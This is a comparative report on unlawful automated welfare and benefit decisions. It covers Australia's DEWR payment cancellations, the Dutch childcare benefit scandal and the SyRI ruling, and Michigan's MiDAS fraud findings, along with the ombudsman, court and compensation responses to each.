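Outside lawyers raised the problem of the missing discretion in September 2023, while advising DEWR on a separate issue. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The head of the department paused these cancellations on 4 July, and the lawyers completed their advice in September.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped cancelling payments as soon as it heard of the risk, but he thought it knew enough to do so by March. When a lawyer's doubts are only preliminary, a department might reasonably hesitate to suspend a penalty that Parliament has enacted. But DEWR could have resumed cancellations if the doubts had proved unfounded, whereas a job seeker could not easily recover from losing four weeks' income.

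The review delay, from the change in the law to the pause, lasted almost 27 months. No tribunal, court or ombudsman ended it.

Another 45 people had their payments automatically cancelled after the head of DEWR had decided to pause cancellations. According to a footnote in the first report, these cancellations came under a different rule, section 42AM, which DEWR paused on 24 September 2024.

The 2022 Act had also required the head of DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with binding safeguards covering fair procedure, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility. Stuart Robert, the minister who had announced the end of Robodebt averaging, promised the framework in response to concerns about the bill. DEWR worked on drafts in 2022 and 2023. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, DEWR postponed the framework so that it would match new government-wide rules on automated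 decisions, which the Commission's recommendations had prompted.

The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later. It is less clear whether the framework would have prevented the unlawful cancellations. DEWR said the draft mostly wrote existing protections into law, and those protections had failed to catch the error. The Ombudsman thought better-developed safeguards could have reduced the risk.

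### What the Ombudsman could do

On 27 November 2024, almost five months after the pause, DEWR staff told the Ombudsman's office about the problem and briefed the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a national welfare organisation. ACOSS's letter to the minister, *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024), records DEWR's explanation that it had legal advice questioning how officials used their discretion. The head of DEWR formally notified the Ombudsman on 4 December, and ACOSS raised its concerns with him two days later. Both the notice and the complaint therefore followed from DEWR's own disclosure. The Ombudsman said DEWR should have told him in July.

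Two of DEWR's public statements also left out the lawyers' warning of September 2023 and the draft advice of March 2024. In a note published with its quarterly statistics on 28 November, DEWR said that in July 2024 cancellations had appeared potentially incorrect and that it had "immediately stopped" them. Its web page *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* likewise dates the discovery to July.

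The Ombudsman announced an own-motion investigation in February 2025 and published his first report in August. Its first finding was that the cancellations were unlawful, whereas in 2017 his predecessor had dropped a passage about the legality of Robodebt. During the investigation, the Ombudsman also commented on DEWR's draft repayment plan but made clear that he was not endorsing it.

The Ombudsman could not give DEWR orders, but he made seven recommendations, including that it not resume the cancellations until its systems complied with the law, that it establish the Digital Protections Framework, and that it plan for large-scale repayment after errors. DEWR accepted all seven. Its Secretary promised in *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) not to resume reductions or cancellations until DEWR could clearly demonstrate that the process was lawful.

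### Who lost money, and who got it back

First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, but on average 16 per cent of those using the providers' services. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not establish why. Almost a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with literacy and language. An officer exercising the discretion might have taken such circumstances into account.

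Other figures in his second report suggest that asking people about their circumstances could change the result. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against people in the Penalty Zone. After talking to the job seekers, it rejected 27 per cent of those failures, often because of a medical condition or confusion about the requirement. The people whose payments it cancelled had not persuaded an officer that they had an excuse, but nobody then considered whether cancellation was appropriate.

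Repayment was also complicated because failing to exercise a discretion makes a decision unlawful but does not prove that a proper decision would have gone the other way. DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if someone had exercised the discretion properly. It used a discretionary compensation scheme because, it said, limits on arrears left no practical remedy under social security law.

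DEWR first searched its own records and recommended compensation for 603 people. It invited the other 361 to send more information. Only 54 did, and 37 of them were successful. A further search added 11 people, which brought the total to 651, about two-thirds of those affected. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received an average of about $1,445 each.

The Ombudsman found this process neither fair nor reasonable. Because of the agencies' error, people had to find evidence of their circumstances from up to three years earlier. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when or why their payments had been cancelled. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim, and by December nobody had done so. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have invited people to describe all their losses, including stress and trauma, before deciding what to pay.

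DEWR had some reason to examine each case, since some people might have lost their payments even under a lawful process. But the low response rate weakens the argument for asking people to prove that they would not have. More than two-thirds of those who replied received compensation. People with strong claims were probably more likely to reply, but some of the 307 who did not may well have had good claims too.

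In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations that applied to it. Services Australia did not accept a recommendation to review the immediate suspension of payments in the Penalty Zone, saying this was a policy matter for DEWR.

### The much larger number under section 42AM

The 964 people are a small part of a larger group. Section 42AM applies to people whose payments are already on hold. After DEWR notifies them of a "reconnection requirement", such as contacting their provider, they have four weeks to meet it or give a valid reason for their original failure. If they do neither, they can lose the payment altogether.

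The software counted the four weeks from the wrong date, which generally shortened the period by two days. The fault dated from December 2020, and DEWR found it in September 2024 while making other changes to the system, according to its *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*. It went unnoticed for almost four years even though, unlike the missing discretion, it was a simple calculation error.

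Estimates of the number affected rose sharply. In March 2025, when DEWR paused more types of penalty, ACOSS said the newly revealed failures had affected over 10,000 people. Later that year Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, used public data to estimate about 310,000 unlawful cancellations. DEWR had previously acknowledged 9,510, but its representative Bronwyn Field said the department's own analysis was "in the vicinity of" the new estimate, according to Puresource News. Field added that some people had found paid work and that those still eligible for benefits were "a much smaller cohort".

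The two positions are compatible. Cancelling a payment too early is unlawful even if the person has just started a job, but that person may lose no money. The 310,000 figure is therefore a better measure of how often the system broke the law than of how many people lost money. The Ombudsman did not investigate these cancellations, but he said DEWR should apply his recommendations when correcting them.

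In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation, and the new process addresses several of his criticisms. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* acknowledges that the department was at fault and promises letters explaining what the cancellation was for and when it happened. People can claim for additional losses in the same application. A written statement will usually be enough evidence for the lost benefit, according to *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments*. But people still have to apply, whereas DEWR used its own records to pay most of those who received money for the 985 earlier cancellations.

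Cancellations under section 42AM resumed on 26 October 2026, after DEWR corrected the dates and rewrote the notices. Simon Duggan, who now heads the department, expects cancellations under section 42AF(2) to resume in the first quarter of 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, he says they will stay paused until the process includes human involvement and, where the law requires it, discretion. The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft in late October, more than four years after Parliament required it.

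*Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) is a joint objection from five welfare and legal groups. The groups argued that DEWR had not shown its processes were now lawful, and noted more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in one year before the pause. DEWR has kept to the Ombudsman's first recommendation, which concerned only section 42AF(2), but it has restarted another kind of cancellation without the safeguards he also told it to put in place.

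### Mr D and the wrongly recorded tribunal result

No job seeker is known to have spotted the missing discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (September 2025) describes another case, in which the affected man, whom it calls Mr D, identified the mistake straight away and had a tribunal decision to prove it.

Mr D had applied for a protection visa for himself and his family, and held a bridging visa while he waited for the outcome. The Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa. He appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and one of its divisions set the refusal aside and sent the application back to the department. Three months later another division, dealing with his family's case, said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the first division had already decided it.

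Home Affairs recorded "no jurisdiction" in Mr D's case without the reason. In October 2023 this entry triggered its software to cancel his bridging visa under a rule for people who have not made a valid application for review, although Mr D had made one and won.

His lawyer sent Home Affairs the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. Officials told Mr D to apply again. They refused his first application on the incorrect ground that he had no valid visa application awaiting a decision. They refused the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, although they had information showing it was unlawful. When he complained, the department replied that it could not review a decision once made and that he should stop making new complaints about the matter. His employer had suspended him because he had no visa, and the family went without income for over two months before a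 third application succeeded.

Someone who read the two tribunal decisions together could have resolved this in minutes. The Ombudsman's main lesson for other agencies was to check an automated result when there is a serious question about it. The fault may also go beyond one data entry. If the software treats every finding of "no jurisdiction" as proof of an invalid application, the same thing could happen to other people, though the report does not examine whether it has.

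Home Affairs accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations. It agreed to apologise to Mr D, tell him how to claim compensation, and review both how it records tribunal decisions and why the correction took so long. Earlier, when the Ombudsman asked whether the department had considered compensating the family, it answered that Mr D had not applied and that the information was on its website.

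## The Netherlands: childcare benefit debts and the SyRI fraud detection system

For about ten years, the Dutch tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit if they could not prove they had paid all of that year's childcare costs. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted this rule from 2011 until October 2019. In February 2020 a lower court in The Hague ruled against the government over SyRI, a system that searched linked government records for signs of welfare fraud. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had led to a wrong decision about anyone.

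The Dutch courts accepted the tax authority's method, so parents could use every available appeal and still lose. A parent first objected to the tax authority itself, then appealed to a district court and finally to the Council of State. In Robodebt, by contrast, the Australian tribunal usually rejected the government's method, but the department kept using it.

### How the tax authority chose parents to investigate

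Childcare benefit pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. In 2019, 656,000 parents received it, according to *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a study by the Council of State (Raad van State) of its own rulings. The tax authority's Benefits department pays advances during the year and sets the final amount later. At first it mostly paid without checking, and it started to examine claims systematically only after 2009.

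Enforcement became much stricter in 2013, after news reports that gangs had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect benefits. Members of parliament repeatedly told the government it was too lenient. The department selected parents for investigation in two main ways.

One was a machine-learning model, in use from 2013, that gave applications a risk score. It was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and for part of the time it was in use, its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Officials then manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

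The other was suspicion of a whole group. A special anti-fraud team looked for "facilitators", such as childminding agencies that might be helping parents to cheat. If the team suspected an agency, every parent who used it could become a suspect. Its eleventh investigation concerned an agency in Eindhoven, many of whose clients had a second nationality. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), a report for the National Ombudsman, found that inspectors visited 20 childminders in November 2013 and examined the agency's books the following May. The inspectors found gaps in the records, but had not established whether any individual parent was entitled to the benefit.

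On 9 July 2014 the department nevertheless entered an end date of 1 September in its system for about 232 families. It told them on 15 July that their benefit would stop, and asked for their evidence six days later. By law, the department should first have asked for evidence, sent a reminder if necessary, suspended payments only on a concrete sign of a problem, and ended the benefit only once it had established that the parent was not entitled. It told the Ombudsman that it had not asked first because parents might have used the time to "create" documents.

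The software then made it hard for parents to reapply. It rejected any new application from 1 September because the old entitlement ended on that date. The department said an application from 2 September would have worked, but it deliberately did not tell parents this, and a lawyer for some of them disputed the claim.

### How a 500-euro gap became a 9,000-euro debt

Parents had to pay some of the childcare costs themselves. The Childcare Act had no rule for parents who paid only part of what they owed. The department took the view that a parent who could not prove payment of all the costs for a year had no right to any benefit for that year. Under Article 26 of the general law on income-related benefits, the parent then owed the amount to be reclaimed "in its entirety".

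An official example in the Staatscourant (2019), the government gazette, explains the proportional method that later replaced this rule. A childcare organisation charges 10,000 euros for a year. The benefit covers 90 per cent, so the parent receives 9,000 euros in advances and must add 1,000. The parent pays the organisation only 9,500 euros. The old and new rules lead to very different debts:

| Euros | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional method |
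|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | 0 | 9,500 |
| Benefit due (90 per cent) | 0 | 8,550 |
| Advances already paid | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Amount to repay | 9,000 | 450 |

Under the old rule, the parent has to repay 9,000 euros because 500 euros went unpaid, although the care took place and the organisation received nearly all its money. The parent still owes the organisation that 500 euros. The department often reclaimed several years at once, so debts could reach tens of thousands of euros.

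The amount parents could not account for was sometimes large. In one case that reached the Council of State, the parents had received 15,937 euros in each of two years and could not account for 2,174 euros in the first year and 8,016 in the second. The proportional method would have spared them most of the first debt but only about half of the second.

Most of the 232 families could not afford childcare once the benefit payments stopped. Those who left bills unpaid after 1 September had not paid all of the year's costs, so under the rule the department also reclaimed the benefit for January to August.

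### Why the courts accepted the rule

The Council of State first ruled on such debts in 2011 and 2012, in cases where parents had little or no proof of payment. One family could account for 1,600 of 60,000 euros. Some parents had given their login details to dishonest agencies, which applied for benefits in their names. The judges considered full repayment appropriate in these cases and accepted the department's reading of the law. That reading then also applied to parents who had paid most of their costs.

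The judges had legal reasons for it. Parliament had left out a hardship clause, which would have allowed exceptions where the result was unfair. The Council's advisory division, which comments on bills, had warned that a system handling so many cases needed one. The government did not take the advice, and parliament voted down amendments to add a clause. A court could reasonably hesitate to make exceptions that parliament had refused to allow. But the rule that a parent who paid 95 per cent of the costs should get nothing came from the department's and the Council's reading of the Act, not from parliament.

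The department also argued that parents would have no incentive to pay their share if it reclaimed only the missing amount, because it caught few of those who didn't pay. The concern was fair, but it supports a modest penalty better than the loss of a year's benefit.

Between 2013 and 2015 the Rotterdam district court disagreed with the Council and ruled that repayment should be in proportion to the fault. It set out its arguments in a letter, which judges from both courts discussed in February 2014. The Council did not change its position, address the arguments in its rulings or reply to the letter. Its judges and lawyers debated the rule intensively in 2014 and again in 2016. Some of them later said it had been hard to raise their discomfort with the results, because colleagues put so much weight on treating like cases alike.

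The judges also had a misleading picture of what happened after they ruled. Whenever they asked, the department's representatives said that parents could get a payment plan based on what they could afford, and that it would not pursue the balance after 24 instalments unless the parent was seriously at fault. But the department ignored some of a parent's other debts when it calculated what they could afford, so even parents with a plan could face forced collection. Disputes about collection went to the civil courts, so the administrative judges seldom saw them.

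From 2016 the Council relaxed the rule slightly by setting a five-year limit on reclaiming benefits and telling the department to overlook very small differences. Since 2015 it had also helped to arrange settlements in about 100 cases, roughly a tenth of those in which the department had cut the benefit to zero. The Council concluded that these settlements had probably kept it from dealing with the rule itself. It did not record them, and the district courts did not know about them. Australian officials settled cases to avoid a ruling on Robodebt, whereas the Dutch judges themselves helped individual parents to settle and left the rule in place for everyone else.

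### The Ombudsman's inquiry and the recommendation to compensate

In February 2016 a lawyer complained to the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, that the department was taking too long over seven objections from three clients. She also told him that the department had stopped benefits for all the agency's clients. He opened an investigation into the treatment of the whole group.

On 8 March 2017, before the ombudsman reported, the Council of State ruled for one of the families. It held that the department had acted carelessly and broken the rules on suspending payments, and that the family was entitled to the benefit for January to August 2014. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the department, wrote a memo about the rulings in these cases and warned that the department had acted reprehensibly. The tax authority ultimately did nothing with the memo, according to a later investigation by the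 accountancy firm PwC, which the Council of State cites.

The Ombudsman published his report on 9 August 2017, almost three years after the benefits had stopped. Van den Berg and colleagues found that the department had in effect declared all the parents guilty before it looked at their evidence. Its letters did not say which documents were missing, so parents could not tell what to send. The department decided 41 per cent of the objections late, by an average of 18 months. The Ombudsman wrote that promising to do better in future was not enough, and recommended that the department apologise to the parents who had suffered and offer them compensation for the distress.

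Officials then considered the financial risk of apologising. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang* (2017), an internal note to the state secretary for finance, advised that a carefully worded apology would not in itself create legal liability, though it might lead to moral pressure to pay. The note advised against telling parents that they could claim damages, because this might raise expectations that the tax authority would not meet. The authority had rejected all five claims it had received by then.

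In November the Ministerie van Financiën (2017) told the Ombudsman that it was adopting his recommendation on apologies but would apologise case by case, for example when a parent won an objection or appeal. Instead of general compensation, it offered to apply the March ruling, to be flexible about late childcare payments and to make payment plans easier to get. Parents who thought they had suffered a loss could file a claim.

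The ministry also said that about half of the parents were still not entitled to the benefit after reassessment. The reassessment still used the all-or-nothing rule, so a parent who had not committed fraud could fail it because of an incomplete set of payments.

The Ombudsman's staff met officials in January 2018, and he wrote again in April to ask about the apologies (Ministerie van Financiën, 2018). When the Council of State later accepted that one of the families had been unable to pay for childcare because the department had stopped its benefit, he again asked the state secretary to find a solution for the whole group, according to the tax news site Nextens. Van Zutphen had reached a clearer conclusion than the Australian Ombudsman did in 2017, and nobody had deceived him into dropping it, but the department could still decide what accepting his recommendation meant.

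His report influenced the Council of State, but slowly. Its judges did not at first think the criticism applied to them, because they had ruled in favour of families from this same group. Two years later they cited the report as a reason to abandon the all-or-nothing rule.

### The Council of State changes course

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State ended the rule with two rulings. One of them, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) published with a commentary, concerned a mother of five on a minimum income. The department wanted her to repay 34,566 euros for 2010. She had never received the money, because it had gone to her childminding agency's bank account, and she said that hardly any childcare had taken place. A criminal court had convicted two people connected with the agency of offences involving false benefit applications, including hers.

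The Council had previously held that Article 26 obliged the department to reclaim every euro. It now reasoned as follows:

1. Article 26 says that the parent owes the full amount, but it does not say that the department must collect the full amount.
2. The department therefore has a discretion over how much to reclaim.
3. Under the general law on administrative decisions, anyone with a discretion must weigh the interests involved, and the harm to the person must not be out of proportion to the purpose of the decision.
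4. Full repayment by the victim of a crime was out of proportion, so the department had to decide again.

The proportional method comes from the companion ruling, which applied the same principle to the earlier question of how much benefit a parent was entitled to.

The Council said it had come to see how serious the consequences were from the large number of cases before it and from reports by the Ombudsman and a government advisory council. In the Australian job seeker case, the law contained a discretion that nobody exercised. The highest court in the Netherlands had instead ruled for eight years that the law gave no discretion, and then found one in wording that Parliament had not changed.

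The Raad van State admitted in its 2021 study that it "could and should" have changed course earlier and that it had failed to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect. It apologised. Most legal scholars think the old reading was wrong, though the strict reading of Article 26 has more support than that of the Childcare Act. Hardly any scholars had criticised the rulings before October 2019.

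The study defends the old result for parents who could not prove any payments, since they would have had to repay everything under the new approach too. An external committee that oversaw the study pointed out that the Council had carried out the research itself. The committee added that the interviews gave no clear picture of how far the court's internal culture had delayed the change.

The review delay was about ten years, counting from 2009, when the department began to reclaim benefits systematically. The Council received 1,875 childcare benefit appeals between 2008 and 2020 and ruled on 1,591. About 1,000 of these rulings concerned benefits cut to zero. The judges saw the problem repeatedly, unlike in cases where a fault went unnoticed because nobody appealed.

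### Nationality data and the parliamentary inquiries

All these rulings concerned payments, contracts and deadlines. A judge hearing an appeal about one family's invoices had no reason to ask how the department had selected that family. The Ombudsman did not set out to examine the use of nationality either.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law and can demand access to an agency's systems, investigated after press reports. In July 2020 it found three violations. The department had kept data on the second nationality of Dutch citizens, which it had not needed since 2014, and still held such data on about 1.4 million people in 2018. It had also used nationality as an indicator in its risk model and used it in searches for organised fraud. The authority called both uses discriminatory and in 2021 imposed a fine of 2.75 million euros.

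These findings do not show how many parents lost money because of their nationality. Inclusion in the risk model made a check more likely, but the all-or-nothing rule created the debt. The combination was especially harmful because few families could have produced every receipt, and the department most closely checked foreign nationals and people it associated with suspected agencies.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in late 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the treatment of the parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. The committee blamed the administrative courts as well as ministers, officials and parliament itself. It said the highest court should have used general principles of good administration to set the statute aside.

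On this point the committee asked for more than the Council of State believed it could do. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether Acts of Parliament are constitutional, and established case law prevents them from using general principles to override an Act that leaves no choice. But in 2019 the Council found a milder reading of the same words, so it did not need to override anything. A second parliamentary inquiry, which examined fraud policy more widely, reported in February 2024 that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people.

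### Compensation by 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent who had suffered from the department's approach. By the end of 2025 the compensation agency had assessed almost all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament. Most of the remaining work concerns parents who want compensation for additional losses.

The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, that about 60 per cent of the parents recognised as victims received exactly 30,000 euros and the rest received more. Payments averaged about 40,400 euros and totalled more than 1.7 billion euros. These figures imply that the agency recognised roughly 42,000 parents as victims. The total excludes payments for additional losses and to the parents' children, as well as the cost of running the operation, so the full cost is much higher.

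Senators had asked how often the compensation exceeded the actual harm, and the government replied with these figures but gave no estimate. In July, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) referred to newspaper reports of possible overcompensation. A fixed minimum will overpay some people, but it also spares parents from having to document their losses to the government that had ruined them over missing documents. The Australian job seeker scheme asked many people for evidence, and most of them never replied.

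### What SyRI linked and what the state kept secret

SyRI stands for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication". Public bodies had exchanged data to find fraud since 2003, and legislation adopted in 2013 gave SyRI a broader legal basis. The Data Protection Authority and the Council of State's advisory division objected that the proposals hardly limited the data the government could use. Parliament passed the legislation without a debate.

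The system could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, debts, benefits and health insurance. The participants included municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the police. As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021), a project worked in this way:

1. The participating bodies and the social affairs ministry chose a risk model, which is a set of indicators of possible fraud.
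2. The bodies sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes and combined the records.
3. The Information Bureau compared the combined records with the risk model and restored the identities of those who matched.
4. The ministry analysed these cases further and sent the participating bodies a list of people or companies worth investigating.

The government published a few examples of indicators. Two people who appeared to live together but had registered at different addresses might be claiming too much. Somebody who had several garages and had owned several vehicles might be hiding assets.

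The Dutch government refused to disclose the actual risk models, the algorithm that applied them or the ministry's method of analysis. It withheld them even from parliament, because it feared that fraudsters would learn to avoid detection. The law did not require anyone to inform people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them. Someone visited by an investigator might never learn why, which made an ordinary appeal almost impossible.

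### How the court could rule without a wrong decision

Six organisations, including civil liberties groups and a large trade union, sued the state together with two well-known writers, whose claims the court did not admit. The organisations challenged the SyRI legislation itself, so they did not need a client who had lost a benefit. They argued mainly that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a letter criticising the system.

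The constitutional ban on testing Acts of Parliament did not prevent this challenge, because Dutch judges may test them against human rights treaties. The state accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide whether the interference was justified. To be justified, it had to strike a fair balance between the public interest in finding fraud and the intrusion on the people whose data SyRI used. The state had to justify what it was doing, whereas in the childcare cases parents had to prove that they had paid.

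On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance. The court agreed that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but it found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The legislation did not specify which facts could justify calling someone a risk, and the state had told the judges no more about the risk models than it had told the public. Almost any personal data could go into the analysis, and the state had not assessed the privacy risks of each project.

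The court also saw a danger of discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in poorer areas that it called "problem districts", and the system might make connections based on low income or an immigrant background. The judges did not find that this had happened, but secrecy kept them from checking, and that counted against the state. In an individual appeal, by contrast, a claimant who cannot see the evidence usually loses.

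In July 2018, less than two years before the SyRI judgment, the Council of State rejected an Article 8 argument in a childcare benefit case. It held that reclaiming a mother's benefit did not interfere with her private or family life (discussed in Barkhuysen and van Emmerik, 2019). The SyRI judgment did not directly contradict this ruling, because it concerned the use of personal data rather than the repayment of money. Still, the law gave more protection to people whose records the state had searched than to a family that had to repay a benefit.

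### What the judgment left open

The judgment stopped SyRI, and the government did not appeal. Only five SyRI projects appear to have taken place, so the immediate practical effect was small. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also stress that the ruling depends on the particular legislation and has little bearing on automated fraud detection in general. A system with a narrower purpose, less data and published indicators might pass the same test.

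The court also did not decide whether SyRI fell under European data protection law's general ban on fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It considered that question irrelevant to its review under Article 8. In that review, it did take into account the effect of a SyRI risk report, which it thought was significant even though the report did not itself change anyone's rights. The court did not say how much of a model the state must disclose, a question that a Spanish court later faced in a case about source code.

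The government continued to link data and score people for risk. In December 2020 the lower house passed a bill that lets public bodies, and in some cases private ones, combine data to fight serious crime and fraud. Opponents called it "Super SyRI". The upper house approved it in 2024, after the government added safeguards.

The agency that pays student grants used its own risk profile from 2012 until 2023 to find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. Students got a higher risk score if they were young, attended a lower level of vocational education or lived close to their parents. The profile selected students with a migration background much more often than other students, although it did not include nationality or origin. The agency kept using the profile after the SyRI judgment. Journalists exposed the pattern in 2023, after finding that the great majority of students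 who had fought the accusations in court had a migration background. The education minister apologised in March 2024, and the government later set aside 61 million euros to repay more than 10,000 students.

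## United States: fraud findings in Michigan and care hours in Idaho and Arkansas

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse about 50,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud, many because they had not answered a questionnaire. The state later reversed most of the findings. Idaho and Arkansas used formulas to decide how much care disabled people could receive at home. Claimants in all three states sued, and most of their arguments were about procedure, namely what the state had told them and when, and whether they had a real chance to answer.

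### The due process test

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from depriving anyone of property without "due process of law". A benefit counts as property if the law entitles the person to it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. The state must also notify the person of its reasons in enough detail for the person to dispute them.

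How much procedure a state owes depends on the case. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court decided in *Mathews* that the government could stop disability benefits before a full hearing.

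The second factor lets a judge consider how often a system is wrong across all cases, not only whether it was wrong about the claimant. Claimants do not have to prove that the decision was wrong. Someone who was overpaid can still win if the state took the money back without telling them why.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency spent 47 million dollars on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. A federal judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. The fullest description is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by people whom the agency had accused. A fully automated case went through five steps:

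1. MiDAS flagged a discrepancy, for example between an employer's wage records and a claim.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. It applied the logic trees. If the claimant had not replied in time, it recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency.
4. It issued notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
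5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it arranged to seize their tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages.

Many discrepancies came from averaging, a method Robodebt later applied to annual income. MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks, so a woman who claimed benefits in January and started a job in March would appear to have worked while claiming. A dissenting judge explains this in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, FindLaw's text of a 2023 appeal ruling in the same lawsuit.

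In Australia this error produced a debt, but Michigan's system also inferred from it that the person had lied. The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, without using the word "fraud", and answering "no" did not affect the result. The result depended on a second question, which asked why the claimant believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. The system made a finding of fraud if the claimant chose "I needed the money" or either of two answers saying that somebody else had filed the claim or reported for the claimant. Four other answers led to a finding of an honest mistake, and the claimant still had to repay the money. Only "Other" took the case out of the automated process.

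The form invited claimants to add a statement and evidence, but MiDAS ignored them unless the claimant had chosen "Other". It also had no way to judge intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

Most of the automated fraud findings were made because people did not reply to a questionnaire, according to a federal investigation that the dissenting judge cites. People had good reasons for not replying. MiDAS searched six years of old claims, so many of the people accused had long since found work. Letters went to the last address on file, or the questionnaire was posted to an online account that the person no longer used. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and the agency did not follow them up. State auditors found that the agency had left more than 90 per cent of calls to the number on its notices unanswered.

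The agency decided that Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the lawsuit is named, was not entitled to 7,095 dollars in benefits she had received. It added a penalty of 28,380 dollars and charged interest at 1 per cent a month. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the fund that received such penalties and interest grew from a little over 3 million dollars in 2011 to about 155 million in 2016.

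People who did appeal had trouble preparing. According to the dissenting judge's account of the evidence, neither they nor the administrative law judges who heard their appeals could see the MiDAS file. The agency later began sending the judges its reasons without telling the claimants. When some of the judges objected, the agency removed those judges from fraud appeals.

The Detroit Free Press obtained records showing that MiDAS also accused people of fraud without all the information it needed, because of a fault in importing data, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

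### How often the findings were wrong

The figure in that headline is the best known about MiDAS, but it covers only some of the cases. In 2016 Michigan re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made on its own. The state overturned 20,965 (93 per cent) and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017).

Sources disagree about who did this review. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that the agency did it. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, attributed it to the state's Auditor General and treated the error rate as a reason to let the lawsuit proceed. The claimants' lawyers later conceded that the state had never given them the Auditor General's report they had cited, and that they had taken the error rate from news articles.

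The agency's final count is more complete. It covers all 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Cases re-examined | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, decided by computer alone (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final count, decided by computer alone (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
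| Final count, flagged by computer and then referred to staff (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, the two groups in the final count contain about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent. Staff involvement cut the error rate by about half, to 44 per cent, which is still very high for an accusation of fraud. One reason it stayed high is that staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer.

People whose fraud findings were reversed usually still owed money. In most of these cases, the agency said, they had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, it found that they had not earned the reported wages in the weeks when they claimed. The 93 per cent error rate therefore applies to findings of fraud, not to findings of overpayment. The distinction mattered to claimants because the penalty depended on fraud.

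The reasons for reversal also show that the evidence had been thin. By May 2017 the agency had overturned 6,872 findings in cases that involved staff. In 72 per cent of these it had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the federal Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency now reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many were slow to do, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Some of the claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency could not show it.

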